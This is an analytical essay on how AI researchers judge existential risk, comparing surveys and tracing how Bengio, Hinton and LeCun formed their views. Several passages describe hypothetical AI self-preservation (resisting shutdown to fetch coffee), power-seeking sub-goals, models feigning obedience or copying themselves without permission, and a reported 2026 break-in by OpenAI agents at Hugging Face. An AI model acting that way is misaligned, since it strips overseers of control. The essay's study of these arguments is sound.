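University College London researchers surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about what worried them most, and the results seem to contradict those of AI Impacts. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) states in its headline that the survey "suggests not". The London team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

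These figures show which concern comes to mind first, not how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Researchers who named something else may still be concerned about extinction, just as the 93% who didn't name jobs may still be concerned about jobs. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked respondents to rate how much concern each of eleven problems deserved, so the two formats can be compared directly.

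| Problem | Named as the greatest worry (University College London) | Deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 86% |
| Inequality | 3.8% | 71% |

When researchers can name only one concern, they leave out most of their concerns. The surveys rank these concerns in a fairly similar order. In AI Impacts' ratings, too, misinformation came first, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. Even so, for each of the eleven problems, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

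The London team's categories also separate worries that discussions of existential risk usually group together. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 1.6% concerned unspecified dangers from unsafe AI, and 1.0% concerned people losing their agency or purpose. One answer in that last group was "Eventual disempowerment of humans". Together with the 3.4%, these categories cover at most 10% of the answers, and some of those people were surely not thinking of a permanent catastrophe. Karanam acknowledges the larger group who worried about control. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own in 2023. A low response rate makes bias more likely, but the results could differ without it, because the London survey recorded people's greatest worry and the AI Impacts survey recorded probability estimates.

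Agreement with a statement is hard to interpret. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, two people who both put the chance of a nuclear-scale catastrophe at 3% could have given opposite answers about whether it was plausible. People can also agree with statements that appear to conflict, as some experts in Field's survey did.

Even two questions about probabilities can produce very different figures. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five possibilities. Those asked directly about extinction or disempowerment gave a mean of 16.2%. The 9% ought to be the higher figure, since that question covered any extremely bad outcome and assumed that very advanced machines exist. Respondents probably gave a lower number because they had to leave room for the good outcomes.

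Adding a detail to the question raised the mean estimate. The mean was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, and 19.4% for extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The specific case can't be more likely than the general one, which includes it. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. A description of how something might happen makes it easier to imagine, and people then judge it more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

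The same researcher could appear in one report as worried about extinction and in another as an optimist. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In wave 8 of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years to be positive. A month later, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. These answers are compatible, and a journalist could cite any of them as what experts think.

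### Why sooner need not mean riskier

The format also partly explains why the dates in AI Impacts' surveys changed while the risk estimates didn't. When AI Impacts asks about "extremely bad" outcomes, it tells respondents to assume that machines will overtake humans, so the date matters only if it changes how well prepared people will be. The main question about extinction has no deadline. AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction within the next 100 years, but only in 2023, so there are no answers from other years to compare.

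A deadline might not have changed the answers much either. Suppose a researcher's estimate of the chance that such machines arrive within a century rises from 80% to 90%, and the researcher thinks the machines would then have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk rises from 4.8% to 5.4%, and most people would round both figures to 5%.

Researchers may also expect very capable systems to stay under control. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, a claim close to the alignment argument. The only trait the median respondent considered less likely than not was "Take actions to attain power", the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. Someone who accepts that AI will surprise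 its designers but doubts that it will seek power can come to expect very capable AI thirteen years sooner without becoming more worried about extinction.

Some groups combine early dates with high risk estimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one such group of forecasters. Half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance. Epoch AI notes that this combination is fairly common in the AI safety community, so a shared social circle may explain it as well as a logical link between the two views does. The evidence from a wider group is mixed. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than the others did. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for Europeans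 and North Americans, but the medians for "extremely bad" outcomes were the same.

The speed of AI progress matters to experts when a question draws attention to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

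| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Humanity might recover from such a catastrophe, so these figures can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5% or with the 3% chance of extinction that AI experts gave in the institute's 2022 tournament.

Both optimistic and pessimistic panellists explained that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. This reason could apply even if AI systems were equally hard to align in the slow and fast scenarios. Panellists may also have given different answers because being asked to compare the two scenarios suggested that the difference was important.

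The fivefold difference is compatible with the flat trend in AI Impacts' surveys. The institute compared two very different scenarios for 2030, whereas a researcher who reads about a new model usually becomes only somewhat more confident that progress will be fast. For someone who holds the median views in the table and considers only these two scenarios, a 20% chance of rapid progress implies a risk by 2100 of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. Raising that chance to 30% brings the risk to 4.4%. A survey in which most people round to the nearest 5% would have trouble detecting this increase.

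Panellists disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone with that view could expect rapid progress to cause serious harm and still think catastrophe unlikely. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. They answered about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the institute asks the same people the same questions again, their answers will show whether such incidents made them more worried about catastrophe or more confident that governments would act.

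## Yoshua Bengio, who read the arguments in 2019 and changed his mind in 2023

Surveys can show that researchers have changed their answers, but they reveal little about how any one person's mind changed. Yoshua Bengio has left an unusually full record of how his did. A professor at the University of Montreal, he shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. He once worried that fear-mongering about AI would drive away investors and students, but in 2023 he began to warn that AI could cause human extinction. He had understood one of the main arguments for that conclusion about four years earlier but had continued his research as before.

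### From the preprint to the pause letter

Bengio's fullest account is *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. He had read and assessed a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of AI systems whose objectives don't match human intentions. Bengio writes that he understood this "intellectually" but had not fully digested what it meant for him emotionally or for his career. He still thought AI research was on a good course and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

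His reasons were common in the field. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and society would benefit from weaker systems long before then. It also seemed hard to design safety mechanisms for machines that nobody could yet describe. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still a long way from system 2 reasoning. Within a month or two, he concluded that the best AI systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, though he thought its developers had probably changed little besides using more computing power and more or better training. He had argued in his papers that such reasoning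 needed ingredients that neural networks lacked, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply them. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

That spring he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

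Bengio wrote the essay about five months after the letter, and it may conflate some events. Just after mentioning his signature, he describes Auto-GPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. Auto-GPT came out about a week after the letter, so it may have deepened his concern but can hardly have prompted him to sign.

### A conclusion waiting for a date

In an Obsolete interview that autumn, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he described the change as "one plus one equals two". Russell's book had begun to convince him that making advanced AI safe was not easy, and ChatGPT convinced him that such AI might be only five years away.

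A formula in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, shows how much the date can matter. Bengio asks readers to estimate the probabilities of four statements:

- A: Within 10 years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: If so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: If so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
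- D: If B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

Suppose a researcher puts B and C at 20% each and D at 50%. If A is at 2%, the risk is about 0.4%. If the researcher raises A to 50% after seeing a new system, the risk rises to 9%, even though their view of misalignment has not changed. Without the 10-year deadline, the effect would be much smaller for anyone who already expected superhuman AI eventually.

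ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably changed Bengio's AI timelines, because they contradicted views he had expressed in public. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, an online post, quotes a 2016 interview in which he said that machines learned slowly from millions of labelled examples and that "We're missing something big". By 2023, systems built on familiar principles could take on a new task from a few examples or an explanation in words.

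But Bengio seems to have revised his dates more than most researchers who saw the same systems. AI Impacts' respondents gave machines even odds of beating people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than before. That is still four years after the end of Bengio's range, though the two targets differ. His own research on the missing ingredients may explain his larger revision, because it gave him a specific reason to expect the remaining gap to close. People also tend to overrate methods they have spent years developing.

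His confidence figures are probably too precise, so the direction of the change is much clearer than its size. In June he called 5 to 20 years a 95% confidence interval for *superhuman* AI, and in August he gave the same range 90% confidence for human-level AI. The FAQ also says that superhuman AI "could still be decades in the future", but a 95% interval ending at 20 years would make that very unlikely.

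### Did he find the argument afterwards?

Bengio could have been frightened by ChatGPT first, turned to Russell's argument to justify the fear, and then remembered the argument as having been important all along. Some of the record fits this. He had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, according to a 2023 profile in TIME, and his essay dates much of his reading on AI safety to after the pause letter.

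A discussion from 2019 is strong evidence that Bengio knew the argument for existential risk years before he changed his mind. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a public exchange that began when LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell replied that even a machine told only to fetch coffee would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it could not fetch the coffee if it were switched off. Bengio asked LeCun to respond to this point, then summarised both sides.

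Three years before ChatGPT, Bengio already understood Russell's position well enough to summarise it accurately. He wrote that dangerous behaviour could arise from imperfect alignment and from subgoals that a machine sets itself, even if nobody built in an instinct for dominance. He found it hard "to completely deny that possibility" and wanted more research on it. But he also thought such machines were "not for tomorrow", and gave that as a reason not to be alarmed.

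The debate also shows that Bengio changed his mind about more than timelines. In 2019, he thought it was "not clear we can for sure" solve the alignment problem, but reasonable to expect that people would. He agreed with LeCun that designers have far more control over a machine's objectives than over a person's. By 2023 he was much less optimistic, both about solving the problem and about how long researchers had to do it. These changes are connected, because a problem that researchers could probably solve in fifty years is more worrying if they have only five. But Bengio also credits his later reading, so the technical arguments seem to have persuaded him partly in 2019 and partly after ChatGPT.

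Evidence from that later reading is harder to weigh. Bengio says he hoped to be reassured, and he opens the FAQ by writing that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". That would have biased him against the conclusion he reached. But he had already signed the letter publicly, and in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with lines, students who had signed their answers were much less likely to change them. He also wrote both the sceptic's questions and the replies in the FAQ, and ended "even more convinced" that the risks needed attention.

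### Was Russell's argument necessary?

Reading Russell was not enough to change Bengio's course, because he continued as before for years. He might have reached the same position in 2023 without having read the preprint, since he began reading about AI safety that year and would soon have come across the argument. But already knowing it probably made him change his mind faster.

Some of his concern did not depend on Russell's argument, because malicious people could do harm with capable AI even if it were not misaligned. In 2016 he was more worried about people misusing AI, for example in weapons or manipulative advertising, than about computers taking over. The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About 'Killer Robots.'* (2019) reported his fear of autonomous weapons in the wrong hands. In the August essay, his explanation for signing the pause letter begins with bad actors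 who could exploit the knowledge about people and society contained in language models.

Bengio had taken misuse seriously since well before 2019, and it later became part of his case for existential risk too. He told Obsolete that a few people actually want AI systems that have their own interests and aim to preserve themselves, and could build them on purpose. "You don't even need all the complicated arguments" about alignment, he said. At least two concerns therefore led him to change his mind, and misuse was one of them.

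### What colleagues contributed

Long before he read Russell's book, Bengio supervised David Krueger's master's degree. Krueger was very worried about existential risk, but Bengio says he did not pay much attention. In 2016, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory commented on the post about his interview that the student and Bengio had discussed the subject several times and that Bengio had "moved on this issue". The August essay does not mention these conversations, though its acknowledgements include Krueger among 15 people. Talking to concerned colleagues had apparently made Bengio more open to the arguments by 2019, but it did not make him change his work.

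Bengio and Hinton changed their public positions within weeks of each other. Bengio told TIME that they had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". If so, neither simply copied the other, though they had similar training and were reacting to the same systems.

Bengio signed the letter in March, before Hinton left Google and spoke out at the beginning of May, so Hinton cannot have played a large role in that decision. By 3 May, Bengio had said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though more optimistic by temperament (Associated Press report in Fortune, 2023). In his August essay, he credits a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May for explaining why digital systems that learn as well as people would soon surpass them. Bengio had already come to expect human-level AI soon, and Hinton's talk gave him a reason to think that AI would not stop at that level. Because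 he repeats Hinton's reasoning and not just Hinton's opinion, he was persuaded by a technical argument as well as influenced by a respected colleague.

Fear of disapproval may have delayed him. In October 2023 he discussed taboos among AI researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), and he told Obsolete that existential risk had not been a subject in machine learning. He guessed, laughing, that the share of researchers paying attention had risen from 0.1% to 5%. But in 2019 he debated the question under his own name with two of its best-known sceptics, so a taboo cannot have silenced him completely. He describes something closer to avoidance than to secret belief, saying that he, like many others, did not want to look in uncomfortable places.

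He has also used colleagues' opinions to persuade others. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he supports his case by noting that the three most cited experts in AI are now worried. It is fair to cite expert opinion as evidence, but Bengio is very probably one of the three, since he is among the most cited scientists alive.

In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes long interviews, that newspaper articles and television appearances rarely change people's basic beliefs about AI. In his experience, changing them takes hours of dialogue with one person. His own history suggests that even long dialogue may not be enough while the danger seems far off.

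### Understanding an argument and acting on it

In 2019, Bengio believed that the danger of advanced AI escaping control was distant and that others would probably solve the problem in time. A person who believes both can accept that the danger is real and still carry on building AI without contradiction. On this account, Bengio did not act because his beliefs gave him little reason to, and he changed his behaviour after ChatGPT changed those beliefs.

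He judges himself more harshly. In the 2023 essay he writes that he was "somehow looking the other way". He argues that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they brush aside the thought that they may be contributing to something terrible or take comfort in reassuring arguments. In the 2026 interview he told the host, Rob Wiblin, that he had been "hiding behind" the belief that the danger was remote. He said he had wanted to feel good about his work, and added, "It's not money." That fits his career, which he has spent in universities despite the higher salaries in industry.

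Bengio's forecast was similar to his colleagues'. He recalls expecting human-level AI in 20 to 100 years, and the even-odds date in AI Impacts' 2016 survey was 45 years away. If he had moved the date back to protect his conscience, we might expect it to have been later than theirs. The whole field may have wanted human-level AI to be far off, but his dates can be explained without a personal motive. His continued work on system 2 is better evidence for his self-criticism, because success would have brought the danger closer, and he says it never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous.

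People also differ in how much risk they will accept, which is another reason someone may understand the arguments without acting on them. In 2019 Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving alignment while Russell was not. In 2026 he said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him. In his accounts, he gives no comparable probabilities from before and after he changed his mind, so it is impossible to tell how much his estimate of the risk changed and how much his tolerance for it did.

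### How the story has changed

Bengio has consistently said that ChatGPT made him expect human-level AI much sooner. He told Democracy Now! on 1 June 2023 that using it had triggered his change of mind, and in 2024 he said again that he had expected such abilities to take decades.

Bengio has come to give emotion a larger role in explaining why he changed his mind. In the August 2023 essay, he treats it mainly as an obstacle that makes the conclusion painful to accept. He writes that his 20-month-old grandchild is very present in his thoughts, but does not say that the child changed his mind. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that "love, not fear" made him change direction. In 2026 he told Wiblin that reason alone is too weak for most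 people, who need a second emotion to counter the one that leads them astray.

The occasion explains some of this. A speaker introducing himself may well begin with his feelings about his family, which would be out of place in an FAQ about arguments. But people also simplify stories they tell often, and Bengio doesn't remember his earlier views perfectly. When Wiblin reminded him that he had called worries about loss of control "ridiculous" in 2019, Bengio was not sure of the words and thought he had meant the *Terminator* films. Other people have also misreported his earlier statements. A BBC headline in May 2023 reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone.

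Love for his family cannot explain why Bengio changed his mind when he did. He already had his children when he read Russell's book, and his grandchild was born around the end of 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. By his own account, his concern began to grow only in the winter after that release. Love may well explain why he then reorganised his working life around the danger instead of just revising a forecast. Bengio says he doesn't know why the same emotion moves some people and not others.

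### A diagnosis that fits both sides

Wiblin, who is also concerned about AI, objected to Bengio's psychological explanation of dismissal. He said sceptics explain concern in a similar way, by claiming that concerned people have read too much science fiction or want to believe that their safety work matters. Wiblin finds such claims about himself frustrating and unpersuasive, so he doubts that psychological explanations will persuade sceptics. He thought it better to engage with the substance of what they believe.

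Bengio agreed. He said that people have to answer the arguments against precaution one by one, though this is "not very effective", and that he and Wiblin might be wrong. In his 2023 essay, he had already warned of self-serving biases on both sides, including his own, and criticised both certainty about doom and ridicule of the idea as science fiction. His explanation is most useful for examining one's own beliefs, and is a poor reason to discount someone else's, because nearly everyone in the dispute wants to feel good about their work.

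In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing "Scientist AI", a system trained to estimate what is true without pursuing goals of its own. Fortune (2026) reported in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because he thought his research pointed to a technical solution. By April he thought a small group using AI to seize lasting power was probably more likely than people losing control of AI by accident. He attributes this second change of mind mostly to about eight months of his own mathematical work.

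A technical argument can be a good reason for more hope, just as Russell's was a good reason for concern. But Bengio again believes that his own work will turn out well, and his theory of self-image would predict that belief whether or not he is right. He has also said that deciding to act on the danger saved him from his anxiety. When he spoke to Wiblin, he had not yet published the mathematics, so other researchers could not check whether the proofs justified his optimism.

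## Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who drew opposite conclusions

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, both kept working on neural networks when most of the field thought they were a dead end. Both worked at large technology companies as language models became fluent, Hinton at Google and LeCun at Facebook (later Meta). In May 2023 Hinton said there was a significant chance that AI would wipe out humanity. In October 2026 LeCun said he was not worried about that "at all".

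### What Hinton believed before 2023

*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) describes a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom after a meeting at the Royal Society in London. Hinton did not expect AI for decades, "No sooner than 2070", and said he was "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton said that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, not that AI would cause extinction. Bostrom asked why he still did the research, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

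The reporter asked Hinton whether people could control such an AI. He said that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones, although a baby can control its mother because of her biology.

Three years later, in *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked Hinton when an AI might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. Hinton thought it reasonably probable in 10 to 100 years. He said nuclear war and a virus made by a disgruntled graduate student were existential threats "much bigger than AI", and that people should worry about those instead of ultra-intelligent systems.

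Hinton had therefore doubted that people could control a more intelligent AI at least eight years before he raised the alarm. He gave the same example of the mother and baby when he spoke to Lazarus for *The godfather of AI* (2023). By then he thought AI might overtake people in 20 years, or perhaps five. He told the New York Times, in an interview quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, that he had previously thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

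His earlier view is closer to "true but not urgent" than to dismissal. But he told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", which suggests he had never combined his doubts about control with a forecast. He gave no probability in 2015 or 2018, so he might have called the risk negligible if asked for one.

### Digital copies and biological brains

Hinton's new argument begins with how neural networks store knowledge. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between artificial neurons, and those strengths encode what the network has learned. A brain also learns by changing its connections, but no two brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths wouldn't work in another's brain. People have to pass on knowledge by talking, writing and giving examples, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful business".

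Many computers, however, can run exactly the same network. Each copy can train on different data and calculate how its connections should change. If the copies then combine those changes, every copy learns from all of the data.

Hinton gives the example of diagnosing a disease that affects one person in two million. A human doctor who sees 50,000 patients in a career has about a 2.5% chance of ever seeing a case. A thousand copies of a digital doctor, each seeing 100,000 patients, would see about 50 cases in total, and every copy could learn from all 50.

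Digital computers with this ability use more energy than a brain, which runs on about 30 watts. A network can also outlast its hardware, because anyone who has saved the connection strengths can load them onto another machine. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us", Hinton joked at a conference that MIT Sloan covered.

Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better and that artificial networks were "wimpy attempts to mimic" them. Then PaLM, Google's large language model, explained why a joke he had made up was funny. He had been telling people for years that AI would not be able to do this for a long time. PaLM was also far simpler than a brain, which has about 100 trillion connections. He concluded that digital intelligence "might just be a much better form".

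According to Fortune (2024), Hinton took PaLM's explanation of a joke as a sign that such systems understand what they are saying. One joke is thin evidence, and he no longer remembers which joke it was. PaLM had also learned from a huge amount of text, probably including many explanations of other jokes. But it had passed a test Hinton set before he knew the result, so he could not easily decide afterwards that the test had been too easy.

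Hinton already knew the facts about copying. He had told Ford in 2018 that "there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths", and that very advanced AI would need a community of systems, because no single system could see enough data. But he compared how those systems would learn from each other to how people do. Evidence of AI's capabilities apparently made him reconsider these facts, and the resulting technical argument gave him a reason to think AI would not stop at the human level.

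The argument shows that digital systems can learn from far more experience than a person can, but not that they learn more from each example. LeCun has long pointed out that they learn much less from each one.

### Why a better intelligence might be dangerous

A better form of intelligence would not necessarily harm anyone, so Hinton also relies on the argument from instrumental convergence. He describes a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control its mother, because control makes it easier to get everything else it wants. People will let AI systems set their own sub-goals because this makes the systems more efficient, and Hinton expects the systems to discover that gaining power is a useful sub-goal.

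He also told Lazarus that AI systems might evolve. If several competed and one made more copies of itself, that one would replace the others, whether or not it was kind to people.

When Lazarus pressed Hinton for a probability of catastrophe, he said, in what he called a "very sloppy" summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50%. This figure expresses ignorance and depends on how one counts the alternatives. If the options were extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, the same rule would give extinction one third. Hinton's answer shows that he no longer considered the risk remote, but it is not a forecast of the kind the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists make.

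In an interview reported by PPC Land, Hinton said he didn't despair about the risk from AI mainly because "even I find it very hard to take it seriously".

### What leaving Google changed

Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving Google. He was 75 and found technical work harder, he wanted to praise Google's caution without seeming paid to do it, and he had noticed that anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he could not discuss AI safety freely "as long as I'm paid by Google".

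He had already changed his mind by then. In March 2023, while he still worked at Google, CBS News asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, and he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say" (Smithsonian Magazine, *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*). Six weeks later he was calling the chance significant. He may have become more worried in those weeks, or he may simply have stopped censoring himself. His resignation is therefore better evidence about why researchers stay quiet than about why they change their minds.

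### What language models lack, according to LeCun

LeCun thinks language is a minor part of intelligence. He told Ford that orangutans are almost as smart as people and have a great deal of common sense, but no language. Babies learn about gravity and hidden objects in their first months just by watching, and in 2018 nobody knew how to make a machine learn that way. He said, for example, that a person can learn to drive in about 15 hours, whereas a car that learned purely by trial and error would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times. The person already has a model of the world that predicts what will happen if they turn the wheel. LeCun expected no significant progress towards AGI until machines could learn such models, and thought AGI might take 50 or 100 years.

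He still thinks this part is missing. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that apart from mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated, according to the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction* (Park, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

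Hinton disagrees with LeCun about how much a machine can learn from text. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he says a machine could in principle think without ever sensing or moving, though sensory input makes an intelligent system much easier to build.

LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and software, are also large. A system good at both has many of the skills it would need to break into computers or improve other AI systems, and neither task requires knowing how a cup falls. Hinton, by contrast, sees progress in mathematics as a sign of what is coming. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a summary of a recent interview, reports that he pointed to AI's advances on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

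Even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, they only postpone the danger. He told Ford that there was "no question" that AGI would come, and his company is now trying to build what he thinks language models lack. His confidence that AGI will be safe therefore has to rest on something other than those limits.

### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

LeCun argues that people want to dominate each other because that desire is hardwired into social species. In his view, nobody has much incentive to build it into a machine, and developers have good reasons to make AI submissive.

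This is a good answer to Hinton's evolutionary argument, as long as people decide which systems get copied. Developers keep the models that customers find useful, so selection should favour obedient ones, much as breeders have favoured friendly dogs. The answer would fail if AI systems could copy themselves without permission, or if a model could seem obedient whenever developers were choosing which models to keep.

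LeCun's argument about dominance is a weaker answer to the story about the spoon, because the baby can learn that control is useful without having an instinct for dominance. LeCun has known this reply since at least 2019, when Russell made it to him in public. He answers that developers can give AI systems objectives that rule out seeking control, which moves the disagreement from motives to engineering.

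### Guardrails and jet engines

*Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast interviews, reconstructs LeCun's case from a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. LeCun expects superintelligence to come gradually, with developers first building a system as smart as a cat, then smarter ones, and adding guardrails at each stage. He says future systems will plan towards explicit objectives that can include rules such as "obey humans", but concedes that language models can't be controlled this way. He compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving their designs over decades, without first finding a general theory of safety. If some systems go rogue, he thinks people can use the good ones against them.

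Roman Yampolskiy, whose 99% estimate is near the opposite extreme from LeCun's, gives the main reply in another episode. He argues that jet engineers could learn from accidents, but no one would be left to learn from one that ended humanity. He compares keeping AI safe permanently to writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

Yampolskiy is right that the turbojet comparison assumes failures people can survive. But LeCun's gradual path would provide such failures, if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never fall, but that doesn't mean it probably will. His argument is a reason not to call advanced AI perfectly safe, but it needs more premises to reach 99%.

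The rule "obey humans" is also harder to write than it sounds. Developers would have to specify which humans, what counts as obeying them, and what to do when an order is ambiguous. The alignment argument is about this kind of gap. LeCun acknowledged part of the problem in 2018, when he said that one question researchers would face later was how to give machines motivations that make them "behave properly around humans". He treats it as ordinary work that engineers have yet to do, whereas Hinton doesn't know whether they can do it. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, Hinton says that people might manage to keep AI systems benevolent once those systems are more intelligent than their makers, and adds, "But maybe not."

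### How LeCun interprets the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he had "zero concerns" about the break-in and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He thinks that OpenAI had put its agents in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI companies do not understand basic cybersecurity.

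LeCun may well be right about the cause. But he also said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is very close to Russell's warning that you get exactly what you ask for. If leading companies can't build a secure test environment, there is reason to doubt they will build reliable guardrails for much more capable systems. LeCun's explanation is better evidence that safe engineering is possible than that companies will do it.

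In the same interview he called effective altruism "super toxic", said its followers in AI companies suffered from "paranoia", and described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "deluded". These remarks explain why he gives little weight to the opinions of many concerned people, but they are not evidence that those people are wrong.

### Where the two sides' reasoning parts

LeCun and his critics could be disagreeing about facts, what will happen, or what matters. Three business-school researchers, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, tried to find out which in *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They collected nearly 500 episodes of Fridman's podcast released between 2018 and March 2026.

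Language models did most of the analysis. They summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. Two models worked independently at each step, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition.

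This produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared nearly every pair of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. For those pairs, they searched for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the pairs | Share of root disagreements |
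|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts together make up about two thirds of the root disagreements. Value judgements make up only about a ninth, less than one would expect from how often speakers make them. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. In the models' analysis, they disagree at root about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

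Koçak, Puranam and Truong summarise the wider dispute as *design versus emergence*. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. LeCun's guardrails and Hinton's sub-goals fit this description well. But the three researchers matched the two sides' arguments by hand, so the label is their interpretation.

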